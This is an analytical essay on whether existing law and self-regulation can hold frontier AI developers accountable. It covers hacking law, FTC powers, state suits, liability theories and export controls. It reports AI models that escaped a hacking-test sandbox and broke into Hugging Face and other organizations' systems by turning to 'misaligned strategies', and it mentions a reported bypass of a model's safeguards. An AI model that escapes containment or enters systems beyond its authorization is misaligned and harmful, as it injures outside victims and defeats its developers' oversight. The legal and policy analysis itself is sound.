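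Emergency shutdowns fell steeply in the decade after INPO's founding, but the commission also imposed many new requirements in those years, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Both bodies missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

Congress wrote self-regulation of the securities industry into law. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules, inspects its members and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can punish FINRA if it doesn't do its job.

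The SEC has needed this last power. In the 1990s economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profits high at investors' expense. The SEC investigated and in 1996 censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police its members. The predecessor agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement, which no one could have forced it to do in a purely voluntary system.

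### What frontier AI lacks

These cases suggest that self-regulation works best when outsiders can see breaches, breaches bring real sanctions, companies suffer for one another's failures, and a regulator is ready to step in. Responsible Care was weak on most of these conditions in its early years, while the nuclear and securities industries met nearly all of them. Frontier AI partly meets some of them.

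A breach is easy to see when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, because the victim can complain. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune. But a developer can skip a safety test, misjudge a result or leave its model poorly guarded without anyone outside knowing. External auditors could uncover such failures, but the Accord doesn't require them to tell the public or the government.

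Self-regulation of frontier AI has almost no sanctions. No industry body can fine an AI developer or put it out of business, as FINRA can with a broker. The Frontier Model Forum, the closest thing to an association for frontier safety, lacks that power over its members because a company can sell AI models without belonging to it. Forum members did average 74% in the study by Wang and colleagues, compared with 41% for the other signatories. Peer pressure could explain the difference, but careful companies may also be more likely to join.

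AI developers share a reputation to some extent. A disaster at one could easily bring new laws for all, and after the break-ins of 2026 the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI talked about pacing development. But unlike most nuclear operators, AI developers compete for the same customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it claimed that the model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. A scandal at one company could increase its rival's sales, which gives each less reason to help the other avoid one.

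The government can also intervene, as it did in June when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. But no federal agency is responsible for supervising frontier developers, with published rules and a staff of inspectors. Unlike a nuclear operator, which knows roughly what would lead the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to close its plant, an AI company has to guess what would provoke the administration. It may reasonably conclude that staying on good terms with the White House matters more than safety.

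### Would AI be treated like aviation and finance?

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chair, leads the White House task force on AI. He argues that the country can handle AI as it handled earlier industries. "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," he told CNBC on 30 September, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He said the SEC under him also promoted both investment and investor protection.

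Clayton has a point, because safety rules can help an industry grow. In the 1920s the aviation industry asked for federal regulation because crashes were frightening customers away, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926.

But both of his examples have statutory regulators with powers that no agency has over frontier AI. Aviation law is closer to a sweeping statute than to the Accord. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, and it can ground the whole fleet if it finds a dangerous fault. A company that wants to list its shares must file detailed disclosures with the SEC and wait for them to take effect before completing the sale.

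Aviation also shows that promoting an industry can conflict with keeping it safe. The FAA originally had both jobs, but Congress removed its duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people, and critics accused the agency of being too close to the airlines. The agency later let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress responded by tightening the FAA's control over such delegated work.

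Clayton's examples are a poor argument for relying on voluntary promises, because in both industries a regulator can overrule companies' own checks. This doesn't mean that AI needs its own FAA. Engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how AI models fail, so a government certificate would mean less for a model than for a plane.

Clayton's task force may recommend something firmer. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said in October that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and the group is considering requiring AI developers to report incidents. The administration would need authority from an existing or new statute to impose that requirement.

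## Can existing criminal law reach a company whose AI breaks in?

Opponents of a new AI statute often argue that existing law already covers the harms people fear. Jay Clayton argued on CNBC on 30 September 2026 that consumer-protection law, product-liability law, the Justice Department and other agencies can deal with AI-related harm, according to Asianet Newsable. Four days later, Trump announced that Clayton would lead the White House task force on AI.

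The 2026 break-ins are a good test of this claim because hacking has been a federal crime since the 1980s. If criminal law can't reach a company whose software breaks into someone else's computers, civil suits and regulators will have to hold the company accountable.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Clayton's task force, formally called the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to study the benefits and dangers of AI. It also has to review the laws already in force and propose ways for the government to deal with threats such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. Its charter calls for addressing those threats while preventing overregulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Asianet Newsable. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups, operators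 of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

If the 120 days run from Trump's announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The charter lets the group extend this deadline, according to *The Task Force Is Real* (thewhiterabbitreport, 2026), a newsletter article that relies on a copy obtained by Politico. The task force does not appear to have published any findings by early December. Its chairman stated his view of existing law before the review began.

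Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wants the industry to regulate itself. He said in October that the people at the labs "have to accept responsibility", according to *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* in The Straits Times. Whether prosecutors can hold them responsible depends on what they knew and intended.

### The facts that matter in law

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had deliberately reduced the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with one controlled link to the outside world. On 9 July they got onto the open internet, and two days later they broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. They carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days, according to a law firm's alert republished by Mondaq (2026).

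OpenAI's staff knew they were testing for hacking ability, the safeguards were down and the sandbox had a link to the outside. But nobody at the company appears to have chosen Hugging Face as a target or approved an attack on it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source only days later. The company later attributed the break-in to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", as quoted in Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), meaning that the models turned to hacking to complete the task OpenAI had set.

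The harm seems to have been mostly copied data and whatever Hugging Face spent investigating and securing its systems. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site, cites the lack of real damage as one reason to doubt that OpenAI broke the hacking law.

Several other incidents raise similar questions. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organizations during tests that a configuration mistake had left connected to the internet. In May, the software registry RubyGems had to pause sign-ups after an attack involving hundreds of packages. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. Agents targeted an Australian government website that contained health information. Reports describe attempts to hack the U.S. Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Dickinson Wright, agents ran more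 than 16,500 scans against the United Nations.

### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030. Four of its provisions could apply to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face:

| Provision | What the defendant must do | What must result | Usual maximum prison term, first offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization, or exceed authorized access | The defendant obtains information | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
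| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command | Damage that the defendant intended | 10 years if the harm is serious, otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | Damage that the defendant caused recklessly | 5 years if the harm is serious, otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | Damage and financial loss, whatever the defendant's state of mind about them | 1 year |

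The damage provisions and the part of (a)(2) that fits a break-in at a private company both apply to any "protected computer". The term includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, as SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains. Practically every computer on the internet qualifies, including Hugging Face's servers.

Most of (a)(2) is easy to satisfy here. Hugging Face lets the public download models but not enter its internal systems, so the access was unauthorized. Copying data from an internal database also clearly counts as obtaining information.

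The word "intentionally" would make a prosecution difficult. Congress substituted it for "knowingly" in this provision in 1986, and the Senate committee handling the bill said it did not want to punish careless or accidental entry. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that someone at OpenAI meant to get into a computer the company had no right to enter. The evidence made public so far suggests otherwise, because OpenAI built a sandbox to keep the models in.

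The first of the damage provisions, (a)(5)(A), does not require intentional access. OpenAI knowingly ran the agents, and the agents sent commands to Hugging Face's computers, so a prosecutor could try to argue that the company knowingly caused the transmission. But the prosecutor would also have to prove the company intended to cause damage, which is even harder to show than intent to enter.

### Reckless damage still requires intentional access

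Some lawyers think (a)(5)(B) is the best route to a prosecution because it contains the word "recklessly". In criminal law, people act recklessly if they know about a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out that OpenAI ran highly capable models on hacking tasks with safeguards deliberately turned off and some internet access. The firm argues that a prosecutor could call this reckless disregard of a known risk.

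That may be a fair description of the test, but it doesn't fit the provision, which Ballard Spahr itself quotes correctly. The defendant must intentionally access a computer without authorization, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows.

Suppose a man breaks into a hospital's server to read a celebrity's medical file, knowing his method might crash the server, and it does. He is guilty under (a)(5)(B) even though he didn't want to cause harm, because he meant to get in and was reckless about the damage. Now suppose a researcher carelessly lets an experimental program escape from her laboratory, and it gets into the same server and crashes it. She may have been just as reckless, but the provision doesn't cover her because she never intended to access the hospital's computer. OpenAI's position looks much more like the researcher's.

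Ballard Spahr cites two court cases to support its theory, but in both a person or company had deliberately put software onto other people's machines. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), Robert Morris, a graduate student, had released a self-copying program that spread across university, government and military computers and disrupted many of them. He argued that he had not intended the damage, but the appeals court upheld his conviction because the law at the time required intent only for the access. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried to confine its models.

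The other case, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), was a civil suit over a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a car. The court held only that the owner had adequately alleged intent. Porsche chose to send the update to its customers' cars, and OpenAI does not appear to have made a similar choice.

The commentary site Above the Law doubts that OpenAI was even reckless. It compares the reduced safeguards to removing a car's brakes for a crash test, and notes that companies routinely remove guardrails to measure a model's hacking ability. The comparison helps only partly, because a crash test takes place on a closed track. A jury would want to know how well OpenAI had contained the model and whether anyone at the company had warned that the containment might fail.

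Under the third damage provision, (a)(5)(C), a defendant who intentionally breaks in is guilty even if the damage was accidental, so prosecutors don't have to prove recklessness. They must still prove that the access was intentional.

A prosecutor would also have to prove "damage" under any of the three provisions. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Copying a file may not count because it leaves the original intact, although some courts have read the definition more broadly. Altering files or disrupting a service would count.

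### How a company forms an intention

The Act applies to companies as well as individuals. Courts usually attribute an employee's crime to the company if the employee committed it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Corporate criminal liability therefore "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to a source quoted in Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* ("scienter" is the legal term for a guilty state of mind).

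If an OpenAI engineer had told the AI agents to break into Hugging Face, the engineer's intent could have become the company's. The AI agents can't supply that intent themselves. In the law of corporate crime, an "agent" is a person, such as an employee, who acts on the company's behalf, and according to the Mondaq article, AI does not have intent in the conventional criminal-law sense. A court could treat AI as having intent, but this would be a legal fiction with no basis in the Act's wording.

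A prosecutor might try to combine what several employees knew. One engineer might have known that the safeguards were off, another that the link to the internet was weak, and a third that the models were very good at finding flaws. Some courts have let prosecutors combine employees' knowledge. They have been much more reluctant to infer from it an intention that no single employee had, and even together these three facts show only knowledge of a risk.

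Federal law also punishes a person who willfully causes someone else to do what would be a crime if he did it himself. This rule stops a criminal from escaping liability by using an innocent person to carry out the act. But prosecutors must still prove that a person willfully caused the act.

These obstacles could be smaller next time, because every major developer now knows that models can escape from a test and attack outsiders. If a manager saw in the logs that agents had entered another company's network and let the test continue because the results were interesting, a prosecutor could plausibly argue that the access was intentional from then on. Ballard Spahr advises companies to record the risks of each test, how they plan to contain it and who approved it. An honest company could use such records to show that it meant to keep its models contained, though a prosecutor could also use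 them to show a jury what its staff knew.

Even a conviction might not cost a large developer much. Under the general federal sentencing statute, the maximum fine for an organization is $500,000 per felony, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is higher. Individual employees would face the greater threat, because they could go to prison.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling on AI agents

On 4 August, while lawyers were still debating the Hugging Face break-in, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals decided *Amazon v. Perplexity*. This was the first federal appeals court ruling on how the Act applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The case was civil, but the same words in the Act govern criminal prosecutions. The ruling also matters because the Ninth Circuit includes California, where OpenAI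 and Anthropic are based.

The dispute concerned Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, and its optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. Perplexity went ahead anyway and declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts.

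The appeals court lifted that order. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges read this word as covering people and organizations but not software. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their opinion: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool." They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon. They also relied on the rule that courts should read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and worried that Amazon's interpretation could have made criminals of ordinary shoppers.

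The judges limited the decision, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, not whether Perplexity lacked authorization. The case continues in the trial court. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the judges also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one that "accesses" a website.

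OpenAI would have trouble relying on this ruling, because it chose the task and ran the models itself, with no customer between it and Hugging Face. If software cannot be the intruder, OpenAI is the obvious candidate. Ropes & Gray's lawyers warn that a court may rule differently when an agent contacts another company's servers without a user in between.

But the ruling doesn't help a prosecutor prove intent. A Comet user who sends the Assistant to Amazon intends to access Amazon, whereas no one has shown that anybody at OpenAI intended to access Hugging Face's internal systems.

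### Deliberate misuse is much easier to prosecute

A thief who tells an AI agent to break into a clinic's computers and copy patients' records intends the access, has no authorization, and obtains information. The agent is his tool, and it makes no difference that the software worked out the details. Lawyers at Alston & Bird (2026) consider it certain that a person who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organization's systems would be committing a crime, but they find the question harder when an autonomous agent does so without being told to.

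The administration's policy is aimed mainly at thieves. Ballard Spahr presents the executive order of 2 June, which made such cases a priority for prosecutors, as a sign of greater risk for developers. That may be right, but a president can only tell prosecutors which crimes to pursue first, and can't change a statute's requirement that the act be intentional.

In November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to keep prosecuting people whose use of AI breaks the law, including those who target taxpayers, critical infrastructure or national security, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. The department has not ruled out cases against companies, since his memo of 13 October also mentions "corporate actors engaged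 in fraud or other unlawful conduct", as quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

The new task force will write guidance on prosecuting AI-related crimes and on judging companies' safeguards. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, when they open an AI investigation and again before they file charges. This could make prosecutions more consistent, and it also gives senior political appointees early notice of any case against a major developer.

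As of early December, prosecutors do not appear to have charged OpenAI, Anthropic or any of their employees over the break-ins. An investigation could still be under way, because federal prosecutors often keep investigations secret until they file charges. But many lawyers expected no charges. In August, Masnick described a general consensus that the companies probably had not violated the Act, because it requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in.

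Prosecutors' priorities may matter too. TechCrunch, in a passage that Masnick quotes, suggested that prosecutors would have an easier case if agents had attacked critical infrastructure, and might be more eager to charge a Chinese developer. The suggestion about a Chinese developer is speculation, but prosecutors have wide discretion, and they work for an administration that wants American developers to stay ahead.

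### What the Hawley–Murphy bill would change

*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had already announced a bill to deal with this problem, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October. It would create separate rules for those who run AI agents and those who develop them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

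The hacking law would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Software has no state of mind, so a court would presumably have to ask whether the operator was reckless. Hawley has described the rule that way, saying users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way" (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

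Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offenses.

The rule for developers would make a case like Hugging Face far easier to bring, because a prosecutor would no longer need to find an employee who intended the break-in. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, so it would struggle to deny that it had reason to know about that ability. The trial would mostly be about whether the sandbox was a reasonable safeguard for models whose usual restrictions had been reduced. The bill could not apply to the July break-in, though, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

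Hawley compares AI agents to other products. He argues that if a company recklessly makes one that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. Murphy wants the heads of large AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". Their argument has force, because the developer decides how to test a model and can improve the sandbox, while the people whose computers it attacks can do neither.

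But "had reason to know" is close to a negligence standard, and criminal law usually reserves long prison sentences for people who knew what they were doing or consciously took a serious risk. Engineers would also have to guess what a jury might later consider reasonable, unless Congress or an agency specified which safeguards are enough.

The bill could also discourage companies from looking for their own mistakes. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing records of its tests after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the three victims had not noticed. A company that could be prosecuted for what it found might search less thoroughly or delay telling the victims. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report incidents and being more lenient with those that do so promptly.

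Some of the new liability would fall on ordinary businesses that use agents. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's contract makes business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract can shift costs between the two companies, but it can't transfer the developer's criminal guilt.

The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and the senators will then have to reintroduce it. Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. Hawley's proposal would not require a licensing system, however, and he is at least as suspicious of the companies' own plans for regulation. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he rejected both the antitrust exemption they want and any role for them in writing the rules.

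## What can regulators and civil courts already do?

Unlike prosecutors, regulators and people who sue for damages usually don't have to prove what someone at a company intended, so they have a better chance of holding a developer responsible for an accident. They can also act against conduct that isn't a crime, such as exaggerating how safe a product is.

### The Federal Trade Commission's two tests

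The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal agency with this kind of power. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, including AI.

A practice is deceptive if a company says or leaves out something that is likely to mislead customers who interpret it reasonably and that is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

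A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC has used its Section 5 powers against companies that failed to secure customers' data. The unfairness test could also fit a badly contained AI agent, because people whose data it copies never chose to take part in the developer's test. The developer would reply that testing models for hacking ability helps everyone defend against hackers.

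The FTC also has to tell a company precisely what to do. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable data-security program, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order on how to contain a frontier model would be harder to write, since experts don't agree on what counts as adequate containment.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can order the company to stop and fine it later for disobeying. It can also fine a company that knowingly breaks one of the FTC's detailed trade rules, or that knew the FTC had already ruled against the same practice in a contested case. Penalties under the impersonation rule, for example, can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026). The FTC also has difficulty getting refunds for consumers. In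 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that it couldn't use its main route to court for this purpose, which leaves a slower route that requires proof of dishonest or fraudulent conduct.

Facebook's case shows how much a first FTC order matters. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises, and the company settled without paying anything. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating that settlement.

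### A signatory that never hires an auditor

Could the FTC do anything if one of the six companies that signed the Accord never hired an external auditor, despite the White House's deadline of 31 December 2026?

The FTC would first need a statement that could mislead customers. The company made its promise publicly, but at a White House ceremony rather than in an advertisement. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had repeated the promise in its marketing.

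The FTC would also have to show that the statement was misleading. A company that sincerely promised an audit and later changed its mind didn't necessarily lie when it signed. But if it kept telling customers that it followed the Accord, that would be false. The FTC would then have to show that the audit mattered to customers, as it plausibly would to a hospital or bank choosing a model.

If the FTC won, it could order the company to stop making the claim but could not fine it. If the company ignored the order and the FTC counted one violation a day at $53,088, the penalty would be about $19 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford. The company could also avoid the problem by announcing that it no longer followed the Accord, because the ban on deception only requires companies to be honest about whatever precautions they take.

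The FTC's unfairness test would hardly help, since the lack of an auditor doesn't injure anyone by itself. The agency would have to wait for an incident or show that one was likely.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). The inquiry also covers METR, a research group that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to analyze their safety incidents.

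On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as an agency spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and requires the company to produce documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports. Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design. As of 4 November, the FTC had not announced legal action against either company.

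FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should pay for the harm when they instruct agents to run hacking tests that lead to real break-ins. He also said logs showed the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own. That is debatable in the Hugging Face case, since nobody appears to have told the models to attack the company, but the unfairness test doesn't depend on who chose the target.

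### Lawsuits by state attorneys general

States have their own consumer-protection laws, and many allow penalties for a first violation. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its suit, which also names Sam Altman, alleges deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*.

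On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case is over. It would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and from marketing ChatGPT as safe.

A party seeking a temporary injunction normally has to show that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Uthmeier argues that he has to show only that the state will probably win, because Florida's consumer law expressly authorizes injunctions, as WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* explains. The request was still pending in late September, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

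The request about model development would subject one company to something like the approval requirement of a sweeping statute, without any legislature voting on it. It is also the hardest request to justify under consumer law. OpenAI could argue that training a model in another state doesn't deceive Floridians, and that a Florida court shouldn't decide what the rest of the country may use. The requests about marketing and minors fit consumer law much better. OpenAI told Axios it wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

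Other states have followed with suits mainly about harm to young users. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in mid-October, alleging consumer-protection violations, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2 billion, plus civil penalties for each willful violation of its trade practices law, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026). If the states win, these cases could cost OpenAI far more than a first FTC order. But they mostly concern how ChatGPT talks to people, so a victory would do little to settle how a developer should contain an experimental agent.

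### Negligence and defective products

A person or company harmed by an AI developer can sue for negligence under state law. The plaintiff has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused the loss.

The second requirement is the main obstacle in a case like Hugging Face. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, writes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI acted unreasonably in relaxing the models' safeguards. But OpenAI could respond that it needed to test a less restricted model and had isolated the test. A court would have little basis for judging OpenAI's conduct, because the industry has no settled standard of care and the developer holds most of the evidence.

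Negligence may become easier to prove as incidents accumulate. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the attorney Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do. He was discussing the federal hacking law, under which knowing about a risk isn't the same as intending a break-in. His point applies better to negligence, because the court asks whether the company should have foreseen the harm.

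Even then, many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, when nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. The cost of investigating a break-in might fall under that limit.

The case would be much simpler if the intruder had been human. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on Hugging Face, they would read like a confession. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them carefully. The law doesn't treat AI systems as employees, but Weil thinks this rule would cover the break-in if it applied to them, because the models were pursuing the high test score that OpenAI had asked for.

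Product liability law lets people sue the maker of a product with a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a mother blamed for her son's suicide. The decision may help people who say a chatbot injured them or a relative. It would help Hugging Face much less, because OpenAI was running an internal test, not selling Hugging Face a product.

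### Civil suits under the hacking law

Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030(g), for compensation and a court order to stop the conduct. They usually qualify by showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the break-in and restoring systems. They have two years to sue from the act or the discovery of the damage.

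A civil plaintiff and a prosecutor must prove the same violation, including intentional access, but the plaintiff has to prove it only on the balance of probabilities, while the prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A company can't rely on deliberate ignorance to protect itself, because courts may treat someone who consciously avoids confirming the truth as if he knew it, as Alston & Bird's lawyers point out on Mondaq.

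Section 1030(g) also excludes suits for the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware, software or firmware. A victim therefore can't use it to argue that OpenAI carelessly designed its model or the software that contained it. The victim would have to make that argument in a state negligence suit and prove what reasonable care would have been.

### California's AB 316

A California law, AB 316, stops defendants in civil suits, such as those for negligence, from arguing that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers anyone who developed, modified or used the system.

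The law bars only the defense that the AI acted on its own. The developer can still argue that it took reasonable care, that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly to blame. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and deletes a California company's records. The developer can't avoid liability by blaming the agent, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to find the flaw it exploited, and the plaintiff would have to answer that argument.

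### Should developers pay however careful they were?

Weil proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms whether or not it was careless. Courts already apply it to activities that stay dangerous despite reasonable care, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. Weil argues that frontier AI belongs in this category. OpenAI's models broke out of the test even though the company had isolated it, written rules against such conduct and trained the models to follow them.

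Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove what OpenAI should have done differently. The developer would choose its own precautions and could look for the cheapest way to reduce the risk. Weil supports a principle found in bills in Rhode Island and New York. Under it, the developer pays if an AI system does something for which a human could be sued, and neither the user nor anyone who adapted the model intended it or was careless.

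One legal objection is that courts generally reserve this form of strict liability for uncommon activities that create a high risk of serious physical harm, while the break-ins of 2026 mostly exposed data and cost money. A judge may well decide that legislatures should make such a large change. Weil himself calls on state legislatures and Congress to act.

Another objection is that developers may hold back useful models if they bear all of a model's accidental harms but collect only part of its benefits. For example, a model that finds flaws in hospital software protects patients who never pay its developer. This objection is strongest for ordinary uses, where a wrong answer does limited damage, and weaker for experiments that could break into strangers' computers, because those strangers would otherwise bear the harm.

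Weil also recognizes that strict liability can't deter a developer from risking a disaster whose damages it couldn't pay. He would require developers to carry insurance, starting when they use a model internally or perhaps earlier. For risks that no insurer would cover, he wants courts to award punitive damages after smaller incidents, in proportion to the disaster that could have happened.

The Constitution would limit this last proposal. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. If a victim lost $5 million, a court could probably add at most about $45 million, far less than the cost of a power grid disaster. The insurance requirement is more practical, though it would need a new statute.

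### Who suspended Claude Fable 5?

Federal officials can also act before anyone is harmed, using laws about foreign trade and the government's own purchases. They used both kinds of law on Anthropic in 2026:

| Legal power | What officials did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Export control law | The Commerce Department required licenses for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June | Withdrawn on 30 June |
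| Defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March | A federal court in California set it aside in August |
| Supply chain security law, 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic's products from its systems and its contractors' work for it in March | An appeals court upheld it in September, and Anthropic has challenged that ruling |

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic required a license before any foreign nationals could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they were, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

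The letter gave no specific reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

The legal basis was new and open to doubt, as lawyers at Mayer Brown explain in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Lutnick cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. But the department had said in three published opinions that using software over the internet doesn't count as exporting it. Congress was also considering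 a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have had that power. The letter also covered every foreigner, although the regulation concerns particular countries.

One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Such suits are hard to win because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court.

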